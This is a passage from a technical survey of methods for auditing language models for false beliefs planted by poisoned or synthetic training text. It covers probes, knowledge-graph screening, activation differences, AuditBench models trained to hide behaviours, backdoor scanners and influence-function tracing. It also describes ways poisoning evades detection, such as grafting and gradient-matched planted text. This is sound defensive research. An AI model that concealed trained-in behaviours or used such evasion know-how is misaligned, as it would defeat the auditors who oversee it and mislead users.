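The researcher also tracked statements that should become more or less likely if an implanted claim were true. For the dwarf planet claim, one such statement was that schools had updated their science curricula. Scores that started near 0 rose, those near 1 fell, and both shifted more than scores in the middle. For statements that the false claim made more likely, the average correlation between starting score and shift was −0.67.

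The most settled beliefs moved most, although one might expect them to move least. Part of the effect could be an artefact, because a score near 0 has little room to fall and a blurred truth signal would pull every extreme score towards the middle. Unrelated statements showed no such trend, which suggests that blurring is not the whole explanation. A strong initial score on a related fact therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will still believe that fact after training on a falsehood.

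The related statements did not always move with the implanted claim. In the larger model, the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but related statements that should have become more likely fell by an average of 0.02. An auditor who tested only those statements would have found almost no sign of the implanted claim.

A single probe score is hard to interpret without a score from before finetuning. The probe gave the dwarf planet claim 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one before either had trained on the false documents, possibly because the claim sounds plausible. In the finetuned larger model, the cake claim scored 0.47, which on its own would suggest that the model was undecided. The score before finetuning was 0.09, so training had raised it sharply. To make this comparison, an auditor needs a copy of the model from before it trained on the false text and must already have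 thought to test a claim about ovens.

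## How can an auditor find a false belief without knowing what to ask?

Almost every test so far begins with a suspect claim. An auditor without one has to search through everything the model believes.

Attempts to write out a model's knowledge show roughly how much there is. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a crawl that begins with a single entity, such as the engineer Vannevar Bush. A program asks the model for facts about Bush as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It then asks about each new name among the objects and repeats the process. One crawl of GPT-4o-mini took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 on a list of similar size from GPT-4.1. An auditor can therefore afford to list a model's claims, but checking them is hard.

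*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) merged different names for the same thing to produce a tidier list of 38.4 million claims about 1.6 million entities. When people checked 200 of the claims against the web, 94.5% were true and 2% were false. At that rate the full list would contain about 770,000 false claims, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only four false claims. An automated check of 1,000 claims found 0.5% false, which would mean about 190,000 in the full list. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) reports an accuracy of only 75% for the earlier GPT-4.1 list. A planted falsehood would be hard to pick out among so many ordinary errors.

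The false belief might not be on the list. The newer crawl collected about 24 claims per entity, and an entry for cake could easily mention flour, eggs and birthdays but no oven temperature. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced this kind of crawl, warns that the results depend on prompt wording and give only a lower bound on what a model knows.

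An auditor can narrow the search by checking claims against outside knowledge, comparing the model with an earlier version, or looking for side effects of the false training text.

### Checking claims against outside knowledge

A knowledge graph is a database of triples that people or programs have compiled from trusted sources. Screening a model's answers against one generally takes three steps:

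1. A program turns each answer into triples. "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes" becomes (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes).
2. It matches each name to an entry in the graph, allowing for synonyms and abbreviations.
3. It looks for the stated relation between the two entries and flags the answer if the graph doesn't contain it.

According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues' medical screen caught 91.9% of the harmful answers (its recall) and had an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged answers that really were harmful:

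F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The article gives the precision as 81.3%, although the other two figures imply about 80%. Either way, roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

False alarms would make up a much larger share of the flags in a search for a few falsehoods than in the test. If half the answers in the test were harmful, the screen must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates on 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, it would flag 18 of the false claims and about 225 true ones. At that rate, it would flag more than nine million claims on a list of 38.4 million.

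A developer can avoid the crawl by screening the model's answers to real users, who in effect choose the questions. The screen might catch the oven claim the first time someone asked for a cake recipe, but not before.

Matching names correctly is difficult. "Munich" can mean the city or the 2005 film, so Hu and colleagues attach a short description to every entity. When they hid these descriptions from the automated judge, the share of claims it labeled false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. They also found errors in 9% of the synonym merges they checked.

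Failing to find a match for a claim in a knowledge graph is weak evidence that the claim is false, because every graph has large gaps. Hu and colleagues estimated that 36.8% of the entities in their list were absent from Wikidata, a public graph that volunteers maintain. Yet people could verify 96% of a sample of 200 entities by looking them up on the web.

Some falsehoods are also hard to express as triples. A graph may record that ovens bake cakes without recording a temperature. It may have an entry for the Australian bushfires but not record the difference between charging people and arresting them for arson, on which the false story about the fires depended. A graph also lags behind events, so it is least complete for recent claims, which are the easiest to implant. And if its compilers drew on the same poisoned page as the model, the false claim will match the graph.

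### Comparing the model with an earlier version

An earlier version of the same model probably shares most of its ordinary errors, so an auditor who crawled both versions could check only the claims that differ. The auditor would first need to measure how much two crawls of the same version differ.

The activations offer a cheaper comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that finetuning on one subject shifts a model's activations even on text about something else, and that the shift gives away the subject. Their method needs the weights of both versions but not the finetuning data:

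1. Run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both models and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the finetuned model's, and average the result separately for each of the five positions.
3. Convert each average difference into words. One tool, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt in which the model has been repeating tokens, so that the model names the token closest to it.
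4. Add the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests. This exaggerates whatever the finetuning changed.
5. Give the results to an agent, here GPT-5, which guesses what the finetuning was about and can test its guesses on both models.

For a small Gemma model with the cake belief, the words in step 3 included "culinary" and "masterful". In step 4, the researchers asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it began describing a cake-baking method.

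Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which had implanted false facts. A second language model scored each guess from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a guess that named the general topic got a 2, and a guess needed specific claims, such as baking at 450°F, to score higher. In the table, which covers all 33 models, one question means one prompt sent to both versions.

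| Information for the agent | Questions allowed | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method is much better at finding the topic than the specific false claim. For the small cake model, the agent described finetuning on technical cookery with scientific terminology, which scored a 3. Knowing the topic still helps an auditor a lot, because it narrows the search from millions of claims to a few hundred about baking.

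The auditor may not need the version from just before the false training. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues compared the finetuned chat model with the base model from before any chat training. The agent did about as well, although the difference also included all the ordinary chat training.

The trouble is the word "narrow" in the title. Every document in the finetuning set was about the same subject, so a model could predict the text better by always leaning towards that subject. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the finetuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values:

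new activations = finetuned activations − their component along δ + original activations' component along δ

Here δ is the average difference. The change made all three tested models worse at predicting the synthetic documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. The shift was therefore a form of overfitting, and more varied training data should weaken it.

In tests on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, adding ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents weakened the traces. One web page for every ten synthetic documents was enough to weaken them considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2. The belief itself also weakened in the Llama model, but the other two models kept most of theirs.

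Slocum and colleagues already use the one-for-one mixture when they implant beliefs. A falsehood in web data is far more diluted. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, each false token is accompanied by about 100,000 tokens of other text, covering every subject. Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace after broad chat training. Their method should work on a model that someone has finetuned on a single false story and released, but probably not on one that learned the story during pre-training.

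An auditor without an earlier version of the model can have another model ask the questions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests. They taught half the models the behaviour through example conversations and half through synthetic documents, then trained all of them not to admit it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

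The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote many openings of plain text, and the suspect model continued them without chat formatting. This succeeded in 83–87% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents, probably because continuing a document closely resembles that training. Tools that read or altered the activations did worse. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. None of them compared the suspect model with an earlier version, so these results do not test Minder and colleagues' method.

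The document-continuing tool also looks promising for false beliefs, since an auditor could have a suspect model write thousands of documents and then check the claims in them. But AuditBench's models had hidden dispositions, which are easier to find than false beliefs. Flattery appears in answers on any subject, while a false oven temperature appears only in text about baking. The investigating model also has to detect the error, and it may have been trained on the same false text. Even with good evidence, Sheshadri and colleagues' agents often drew the wrong conclusion. For example, when transcript summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, the agents mistook this for a tendency to agree with users.

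### Looking for side effects

Training on a falsehood can change how a model treats things that have nothing to do with it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measure one such effect with a simple question: "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". Tavoxidine is a name they made up. From the probabilities of the next word they calculate

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

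and average it over several wordings and system prompts. The separation score, as before, is the average p for real things minus the average for unreal ones, and 1 is perfect.

Sutradhar and Roger applied the test to 25 models, each of which they had trained on a single false fact. They paired every invented thing with a real one of the same type, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine. The average p for invented things rose from 0.008 in the original model to 0.343 after training on one false fact. The average for real things stayed near 0.95, so the training made the models more likely to accept invented things as real but not to reject real ones. The effect was much smaller for famous fictional things like Hogwarts, where separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

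The table compares this with results from Nutter and colleagues. All the scores are for newly invented things.

| Synthetic documents about | Model | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false fact (average of 25) | Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| A false claim (average of five) | Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| A hidden behaviour (average of four) | Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| A hidden behaviour (average of four) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.23 |

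The hidden behaviours came from AuditBench, and their training documents described a fictitious AI model and the company behind it. Training on so many invented names may explain the larger drop. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

An auditor cannot identify the false claim from a low score. The 24 invented things in Sutradhar and Roger's test had no connection with any of the 25 false facts, so a model that accepts the invented Ondari River as real could have learned a falsehood about ovens, golf or gravity. The auditor can infer only that something has changed, and needs an earlier score from the same model to do so, because unmodified models differ widely. Two released versions of OLMo 3 32B, one for ordinary chat and one for long reasoning, scored 0.72 and 0.35 respectively on Nutter and colleagues' test before any training on false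 facts. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the reasoning model's chat format caused its low score.

A normal score doesn't rule out false beliefs either. The short tags that Slocum and colleagues put on their synthetic documents can hide much of the effect. When Nutter and colleagues added such tags to the documents about the four hidden behaviours, Qwen3-14B's average p for invented things was 0.28, compared with 0.59 without the tags. They also developed a method called grafting, which avoids much of the damage. They train the base model on the false documents, then add the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model. For the five false claims, grafting left the separation score at 0.81, while the models still adopted the claims fairly strongly. The researchers want cleaner experiments, but an attacker could use the same method to release a model with fewer side effects.

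The most serious gap is in detecting falsehoods learned early. Nutter and colleagues trained a Qwen3-14B base model on the documents about one hidden behaviour, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, and then trained it as a chat model on 200,000 examples. The resulting model rated the company and model invented in those documents about 95% likely to be real, but its average rating for unrelated invented things was only 5 percentage points higher than that of a control never trained on the documents. False text in a pre-training corpus would reach a model at a similar or earlier stage, so this test would probably miss beliefs learned from it.

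The same question could be more useful for names that come from the model itself. SDF documents often contain invented people and institutions, like the Dr Elena Marconi who supposedly discovered a pattern in stock trading. An auditor could crawl the model, discard every entity that appears in an outside source, and investigate the remaining ones that the model confidently identifies as real. People could not verify 2% of the entities sampled from Hu and colleagues' list, which would leave about 32,000 to examine. But this method works only for falsehoods that involve an invented name, so it would miss the claim that cakes bake at 450°F.

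### Why backdoor scanners look for something else

Most software for detecting poisoned models, including a scanner from Microsoft, searches for the trigger of a backdoor. A corrupted belief usually has no trigger, so the model gives the false answer to anyone who asks.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested this kind of search on about 800 backdoored models. It assumed a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. The simplest method was the most successful. It inserted each of about 24,000 strings into some 150 prompts and counted how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The researchers had included the real trigger among the strings, and it ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that instead built a trigger step by step never found it.

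If an auditor ran the same search on the cake model and counted answers of 450°F, all 24,000 strings would score close to 100%, because the model gives that answer with any string or with none. Similarly, one of the ToxScreen models, a safety classifier, called harmful messages safe with 97% of the random strings, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. The auditor would also have to know to count answers of 450°F, which would require already having found the false belief.

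One attack in ToxScreen is closer to a corrupted belief. It made models write negatively about Elon Musk when he came up, with no special word in the prompt. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of answers about him were negative. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a defender searching through strings cannot find it without already suspecting that Musk is the target. An auditor looking for a false belief has the same search problem.

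Hughes and colleagues also noticed that some backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 points from those of matched clean models. Attacks that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests lowered the score, while attacks on its tone raised it. As with the real-or-fictional test, an auditor could tell from such a difference that someone had tampered with the model, but not what the model had learned.

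Part of Microsoft's scanner might still be useful. Before it looks for a trigger, the scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make a backdoored model reproduce fragments of the text that poisoned it. This step doesn't require knowing what the attacker taught the model. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and found that it worked best when the backdoor produced one fixed response. An auditor could check the fragments for false claims, but a model that learns a belief from thousands of differently worded documents has less fixed text to memorise.

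## Can the belief be traced to the documents that taught it?

Auditors can search for the training documents a suspect claim came from. These may show whether the model learned the claim from one document, such as a press release, or from thousands, such as recipes, and the developer can then remove or correct them. The search can also help auditors distinguish a corrupted belief from a guess, since a guess doesn't come from a false document.

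Provenance tracing means searching the training text and its records for the claim, which doesn't require the model's weights. Influence functions use the weights to estimate how the model's output would change if a particular example had been left out of training.

### Searching for the words

The simplest search looks for exact matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer publishes all of their training data. For OLMo 2 32B, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in four steps:

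1. Find every stretch of the model's response that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. The tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest product, which favours long stretches and rare words.
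3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, and merge any overlaps.
4. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole exchange.

The tool searches an index because reading the entire corpus for every response would take far too long. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. If the phrase is missing, one of the two entries next to where it would be starts with the longest opening part of the phrase that appears in the corpus. Responses averaging 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds each.

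Exact matching should work well for a press release copied across many websites. It should work less well for the cake claim, because thousands of differently worded documents can teach a model to write a sentence that appears in none of them. The words "preheat the oven to 450°F" would also match many correct pizza recipes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows a similar problem in code. When the researchers renamed variables and other identifiers, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens. The new names broke long matches into short pieces that many documents share.

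Keyword ranking handles rewording better. The standard method, BM25, scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. But it ignores word order, so it would rank a page warning that cakes do not bake at 450°F about as high as a page saying that they do. It could also miss a recipe that gives the temperature as 230°C.

Dataset records include details that the text alone doesn't, such as each page's web address or the collection it came from. OLMoTrace gives the original address for most pre-training documents. An auditor who finds one false page can then look up everything else from the same site, which would quickly expose a source like the fake think tank with its hundred reports.

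### Who can search closed training data?

Anyone can search OLMo's data, but most commercial developers keep theirs secret. Liu, Blanton and colleagues note that their tool would work for any model if the provider has its full training data, so a developer could run these searches for itself or for an outside auditor. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, similarly traced the answers of two of its models to private pre-training data.

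An outsider without access to the training data can search a public corpus instead, as *HALoGEN* did with C4. A match shows that the claim was in circulation, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the claim was absent from the training data, because the developer may have used other text. A company that finetunes an open model has its own finetuning data but usually not the text on which the original developer trained the model.

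### A behaviour that no document states

These searches all assume that some document contains the claim. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn something that appears nowhere in its training text. The method is meant to help dataset owners detect whether someone has trained a model on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and tries to make any model trained on the dataset give that response to that prompt. Putting the pair in the dataset would work, but a developer could stop the model from repeating memorised text.

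Bouaziz and colleagues therefore planted different text with the same effect. During training, the algorithm computes a gradient for each piece of text, which is a list of slopes showing how the loss would change with each weight. They computed the gradient for the secret pair on an already trained model, then searched for other strings of tokens that came as close as possible to

maximum of cos(gradient for the secret pair, gradient for the planted text)

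where the cosine is 1 when two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Training on the planted text should then move the weights much as training on the secret would.

They scattered these strings through a corpus and trained new models from scratch, with different starting weights. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and counted how many tokens of the secret response were among its 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has about a 0.04% chance of being among those 20. In their strongest result, the probability of so many matches by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵, although the planted text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained without the planted text.

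A search for the secret response would have found nothing, so an empty search doesn't prove that the training data didn't teach the belief. But this experiment taught random strings rather than factual claims, and its designers needed to know the target model's architecture and tokenizer. They also optimised the planted text for its gradient instead of its readability, so quality filters might remove it. Writing false recipes would be a much easier way to make a model believe the 450°F figure.

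Another way to search for the documents is to compare gradients. If a document's gradient resembles that of the false answer, training on the document probably made that answer more likely, regardless of the document's wording.

### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for billions of documents is infeasible. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. The derivation here follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

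Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over n examples. Suppose that one example, z, gets an extra weight ε. The best weights are then

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ) + ε L(θ, z)

Setting ε = −1/n cancels z's own term in the sum, which is the same as removing z. At the minimum, the overall slope is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ(ε), zᵢ) + ε ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0

Here ∇L is the gradient. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

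H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(θ, z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Removing z therefore shifts the weights by roughly (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z). To find the effect on a query q, such as the oven question with its false answer, we multiply this shift by the query's gradient. Dropping the constant 1/n leaves

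influence(z, q) = ∇L(θ, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

which is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training example's gradient. A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the false answer and so make it less probable. In other words, z supported the falsehood.

Suppose a model has two weights, H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the query gradient is (2, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 3). The dot product with the query gradient gives A a score of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 and B a score of 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3. The inverse of H has entries 1/4 and 1 on its diagonal, so the corrected scores are 2 × 1/4 × 2 = 1 for A and 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 for B. The ranking reverses because the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight. The other examples therefore constrain that weight more tightly, and removing A moves it less than the raw gradient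 suggests.

In practice, many methods also ignore the length of the gradients and compare only their directions. Long or repetitive documents can have large gradients, which would otherwise put them near the top for unrelated queries. This changes the example again:

| Score | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients multiplied | 4 | 3 |
| Corrected by the inverse Hessian | 1 | 3 |
| Directions only, uncorrected | 0.89 | 0.45 |
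| Directions only, corrected | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For the last row, each gradient is first multiplied by the inverse square root of H, which turns the query into (1, 1), A into (1, 0) and B into (0, 3). B led only because its gradient was longer, so the two examples tie once length is ignored. Technical choices like these can therefore change which document a belief is traced to.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the Hessian has an inverse. Training of large networks usually stops before that point, and their loss surfaces can be flat or curve downward in some directions. Estimating the effect of removing one document at a time is also poorly suited to a falsehood that many documents repeat. If 10,000 documents contain the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, although together they taught the model the belief.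 The scores may still rank those documents above others, but their size is a poor guide to the effect of removing the whole group.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which nobody can store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways around this, all of which first compress the gradients by random projection:

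- **GradSim** leaves out the Hessian and measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction. In the worked example, it would prefer A.
- **TrackStar** estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves, by averaging the products of their components over many training examples and queries. It gives less weight to directions that all the queries share, such as those that come from a common question template.
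- **K-FAC** starts from a matrix that better approximates the Hessian. It treats each layer separately and represents the layer's matrix by two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with two million.

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC. Even with this method, ranking the whole corpus for one question would have taken about as much compute as pre-training the model, so they scored a sample of five million documents.

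### Do influential documents state the fact?

A high score is useful to an auditor only if it leads to text that really taught the claim. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by retraining models without the relevant text. They trained models of the GPT-2 type on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. The test had five steps:

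1. Choose facts that connect two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and that have at least ten sentences in the corpus naming both.
2. For the facts that the model learned, remove every sentence that names both entities. Unless an entity is very common, also remove the sentences that name it alone.
3. Train a second model on the remaining text, from the same starting weights.
4. Keep only the facts that the first model knew and the second did not. There were 261 for Wikipedia and 52 for Common Corpus.
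5. Score the removed sentences along with five million others, and see which rank highest.

Researchers ranked each sentence by its influence on the true statement minus its influence on a false version, such as "Paris is in Germany". On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest. But at most 35% of the top ten results for Common Corpus, and at most 26% for Wikipedia, named both entities in the fact. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind and GradSim last.

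Of K-FAC's top results for Wikipedia, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. A sentence that mentions only Paris can still make "Paris" a more likely answer in general. Comparing only the directions of gradients also favoured very short text, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", in which a single name accounts for much of the gradient. For the cake claim, a similar search might return accurate pizza recipes that mention 450°F and ordinary cake recipes that don't. A developer who deleted them would lose good text and might leave the false belief in place.

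Models trained without the text that states a fact often still answered questions about it correctly. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still got about 400 of those right. The filter may have missed some names, and because the questions were multiple choice, a model could sometimes pick the right answer from general associations. The models were also small and had learned few facts. Still, a developer who removes every document stating a falsehood and retrains should test the new model for that falsehood.

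Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, had earlier introduced TrackStar and tested it on a much larger, 8-billion-parameter model. They searched all 365 million passages of its training corpus, C4, using an 87-terabyte index of compressed gradients. The table compares TrackStar's results with BM25's for about 5,400 facts.

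| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

BM25, a keyword search, was much better at finding passages that state a fact, and TrackStar, a gradient method, at finding passages that affect the model's answer. An auditor looking for false documents should therefore start with keyword search, which also takes less compute. Gradient methods are more useful when that search finds nothing, or finds so many passages that the auditor needs to know which ones affected the answer.

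TrackStar's 51.5% isn't directly comparable with Sindlinger and colleagues' 35%, because it is the share of facts with at least one good result, while the 35% is a share of all results. For facts mentioned 100 to 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of the passages TrackStar returned stated the fact. The two studies therefore agree fairly well, despite the difference in model size.

Ruis and colleagues looked further down the ranking. For 40 factual questions per model, they checked whether the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents. It did for 55% of a 7-billion-parameter model's questions and 30% of a 35-billion-parameter model's. They suspect the rate was lower for the larger model because its questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for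 longer. Ruis and colleagues could also search only a sample of the training documents, which may not have included the most important ones. Some of the answers they found were in Spanish or Portuguese, which an English keyword search could have missed.

The most relevant result for corrupted beliefs is from Chang and colleagues, who traced their model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. They found a supporting passage for 28.5% of these answers, but many of the supported answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's job as "actor", while the reference answer was "comedian". Most of the other retrieved passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was often guessing from loose associations. In one case, it wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", and a highly ranked page repeated the notice "Sorry, this entry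 is only available in English", so the model could make this error without any document making a false claim.

### Tests with known false documents

Researchers can test a tracing method more directly by planting false documents and seeing whether it finds them. Li, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), using finetuning sets of 1,000 examples. In each set, 900 examples were ordinary instructions and answers, and 100 contained the same factual error. One set replaced silver's chemical symbol, Ag, with sodium's, Na. Another replaced Canada with Korea. After finetuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters repeated the error on 78% to 87% of new questions about the subject.

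For each wrong answer, the researchers ranked the 1,000 examples by how likely each was to have caused it. They compared influence functions with their own method, RepT, which works with activations instead of weights. For each example, RepT takes the activations at the last token of the prompt and the gradient showing how the activations at the first token of the response would have to change to make that response more likely, and joins them into one list of numbers. It then measures how closely these lists match. The table gives the share of top results that were false examples, where random ranking would give 10%.

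| Error and model | Influence function, top 10 | Influence function, top 100 | RepT, top 10 | RepT, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver, Llama 2 7B | 76% | 35% | 99% | 94% |
| Silver, Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 43% | 99% | 97% |
| Silver, Llama 3 8B | 90% | 41% | 100% | 98% |
| Canada, Llama 2 7B | 60% | 28% | 97% | 92% |
| Canada, Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 39% | 96% | 92% |
| Canada, Llama 3 8B | 63% | 33% | 90% | 88% |

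Influence functions usually found some of the 100 false examples but missed most of them. RepT found nearly all of them and could also identify the words responsible. For a wrong answer about the element with atomic number 47, it highlighted "Na" in a false training example about Roman coins.

The task was fairly easy, however. All the false examples in a set concerned one subject, such as silver, and probably few of the 900 ordinary examples mentioned it, so a method could succeed by finding every example about that subject. Li and colleagues did not compare RepT with BM25, which might also have done well. When they planted backdoor examples that looked much like the clean ones, influence functions did about as badly as random ranking, but RepT still found nearly all the planted examples.

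Earlier benchmarks had favoured BM25, which ranks text by matching words, because the questions and the supporting text shared so many names. To try to remove this advantage, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, replaced names in the supporting text with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. This made the text false as well as harder to match. The table shows the average share of relevant examples that each method ranked in its top 50.

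| Model | BM25 | Similarity of activations | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 31% | 38% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 63% | 63% |

BM25 came last for all three models. For the largest model, comparing activations did as well as comparing gradients and took much less computing. BM25 may do better in practice, because the test was designed to deprive it of matching words, whereas an auditor tracing an actual answer would search for the false words themselves.

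Even the best methods left more than a third of the relevant examples outside the top 50, though their first results were much better. For the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity nearly always ranked a relevant example first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97. One relevant example may be enough to explain where a belief came from, but a developer who wants to remove the false text needs to find all of it.

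Speed matters when there are many claims to trace. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small model to predict the rankings that gradients would give. On Jiao and colleagues' test with Pythia 1B, it scored the examples in 7 seconds after about eight minutes of preparation, while gradient similarity took 889 seconds. It found 46% of the relevant examples, compared with 49% for gradient similarity. But its accuracy drops sharply on text unlike its training data, so it is risky for an auditor who doesn't know what the false text looks like.

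Different attribution methods can identify very different documents as the likely source of a belief. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven finetuned models. Rankings based on gradients, on activations and on shared words had little in common, although methods of the same type agreed moderately well. A document is therefore more likely to be a source of the belief if several types of method rank it high than if only one type does.

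### Why pre-training data is harder to search

Both of these tests used small finetuning sets. Li and colleagues ranked 1,000 examples, a tenth of them false, and Jiao and colleagues' test with Pythia had 5,473 candidates. In C4's 365 million passages, a method that wrongly flagged one passage in 10,000 would produce 36,500 false alarms. A method called TRAK performed far worse when it had more text to search. *TRAK* (2023) tested it on facts that a model had learned only through finetuning. When Chang and colleagues repeated the earlier style of test, with 300 distracting passages per question, TRAK scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a correct passage always comes first. With 19.6 million sentences to search, it scored 0.001.

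Searching a sample of the corpus takes less computation but can miss the documents that taught the belief. Suppose 250 false documents taught a belief, in a corpus of 3.1 billion documents, about the size of OLMo 2's pre-training data. A random sample of five million would contain, on average, 0.4 of the false documents. About two in three such samples would contain none, so no ranking method could find the source in them.

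A web corpus also contains more competing text. Few ordinary instructions mention silver, but huge numbers of web recipes mention cakes, ovens or 450°F, and their gradients may partly resemble the false answer's. The model's confidence also makes tracing harder, because the false answer's loss and gradient shrink towards zero as its probability approaches 1. Chang and colleagues suspect that this is why TrackStar did worse on some very common facts, which a model learns early in training. The beliefs that a model holds most confidently could therefore be among the hardest to trace from the finished model.

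### What to do with a traced document

If an auditor finds the responsible text, deleting it and retraining can correct the belief when the false examples are few and specific. Jiao and colleagues found that removing the examples identified by attribution methods produced the largest changes in their models' factual answers. But in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got weak and inconsistent results when they deleted influential examples or gave them more weight to change how often four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had a much larger and more consistent effect. They did not test false facts, but many examples contribute to a habit like declining questions, and the same may be true of a widespread misconception. For the cake claim, rewriting would mean keeping the recipes and changing 450°F to 350°F.

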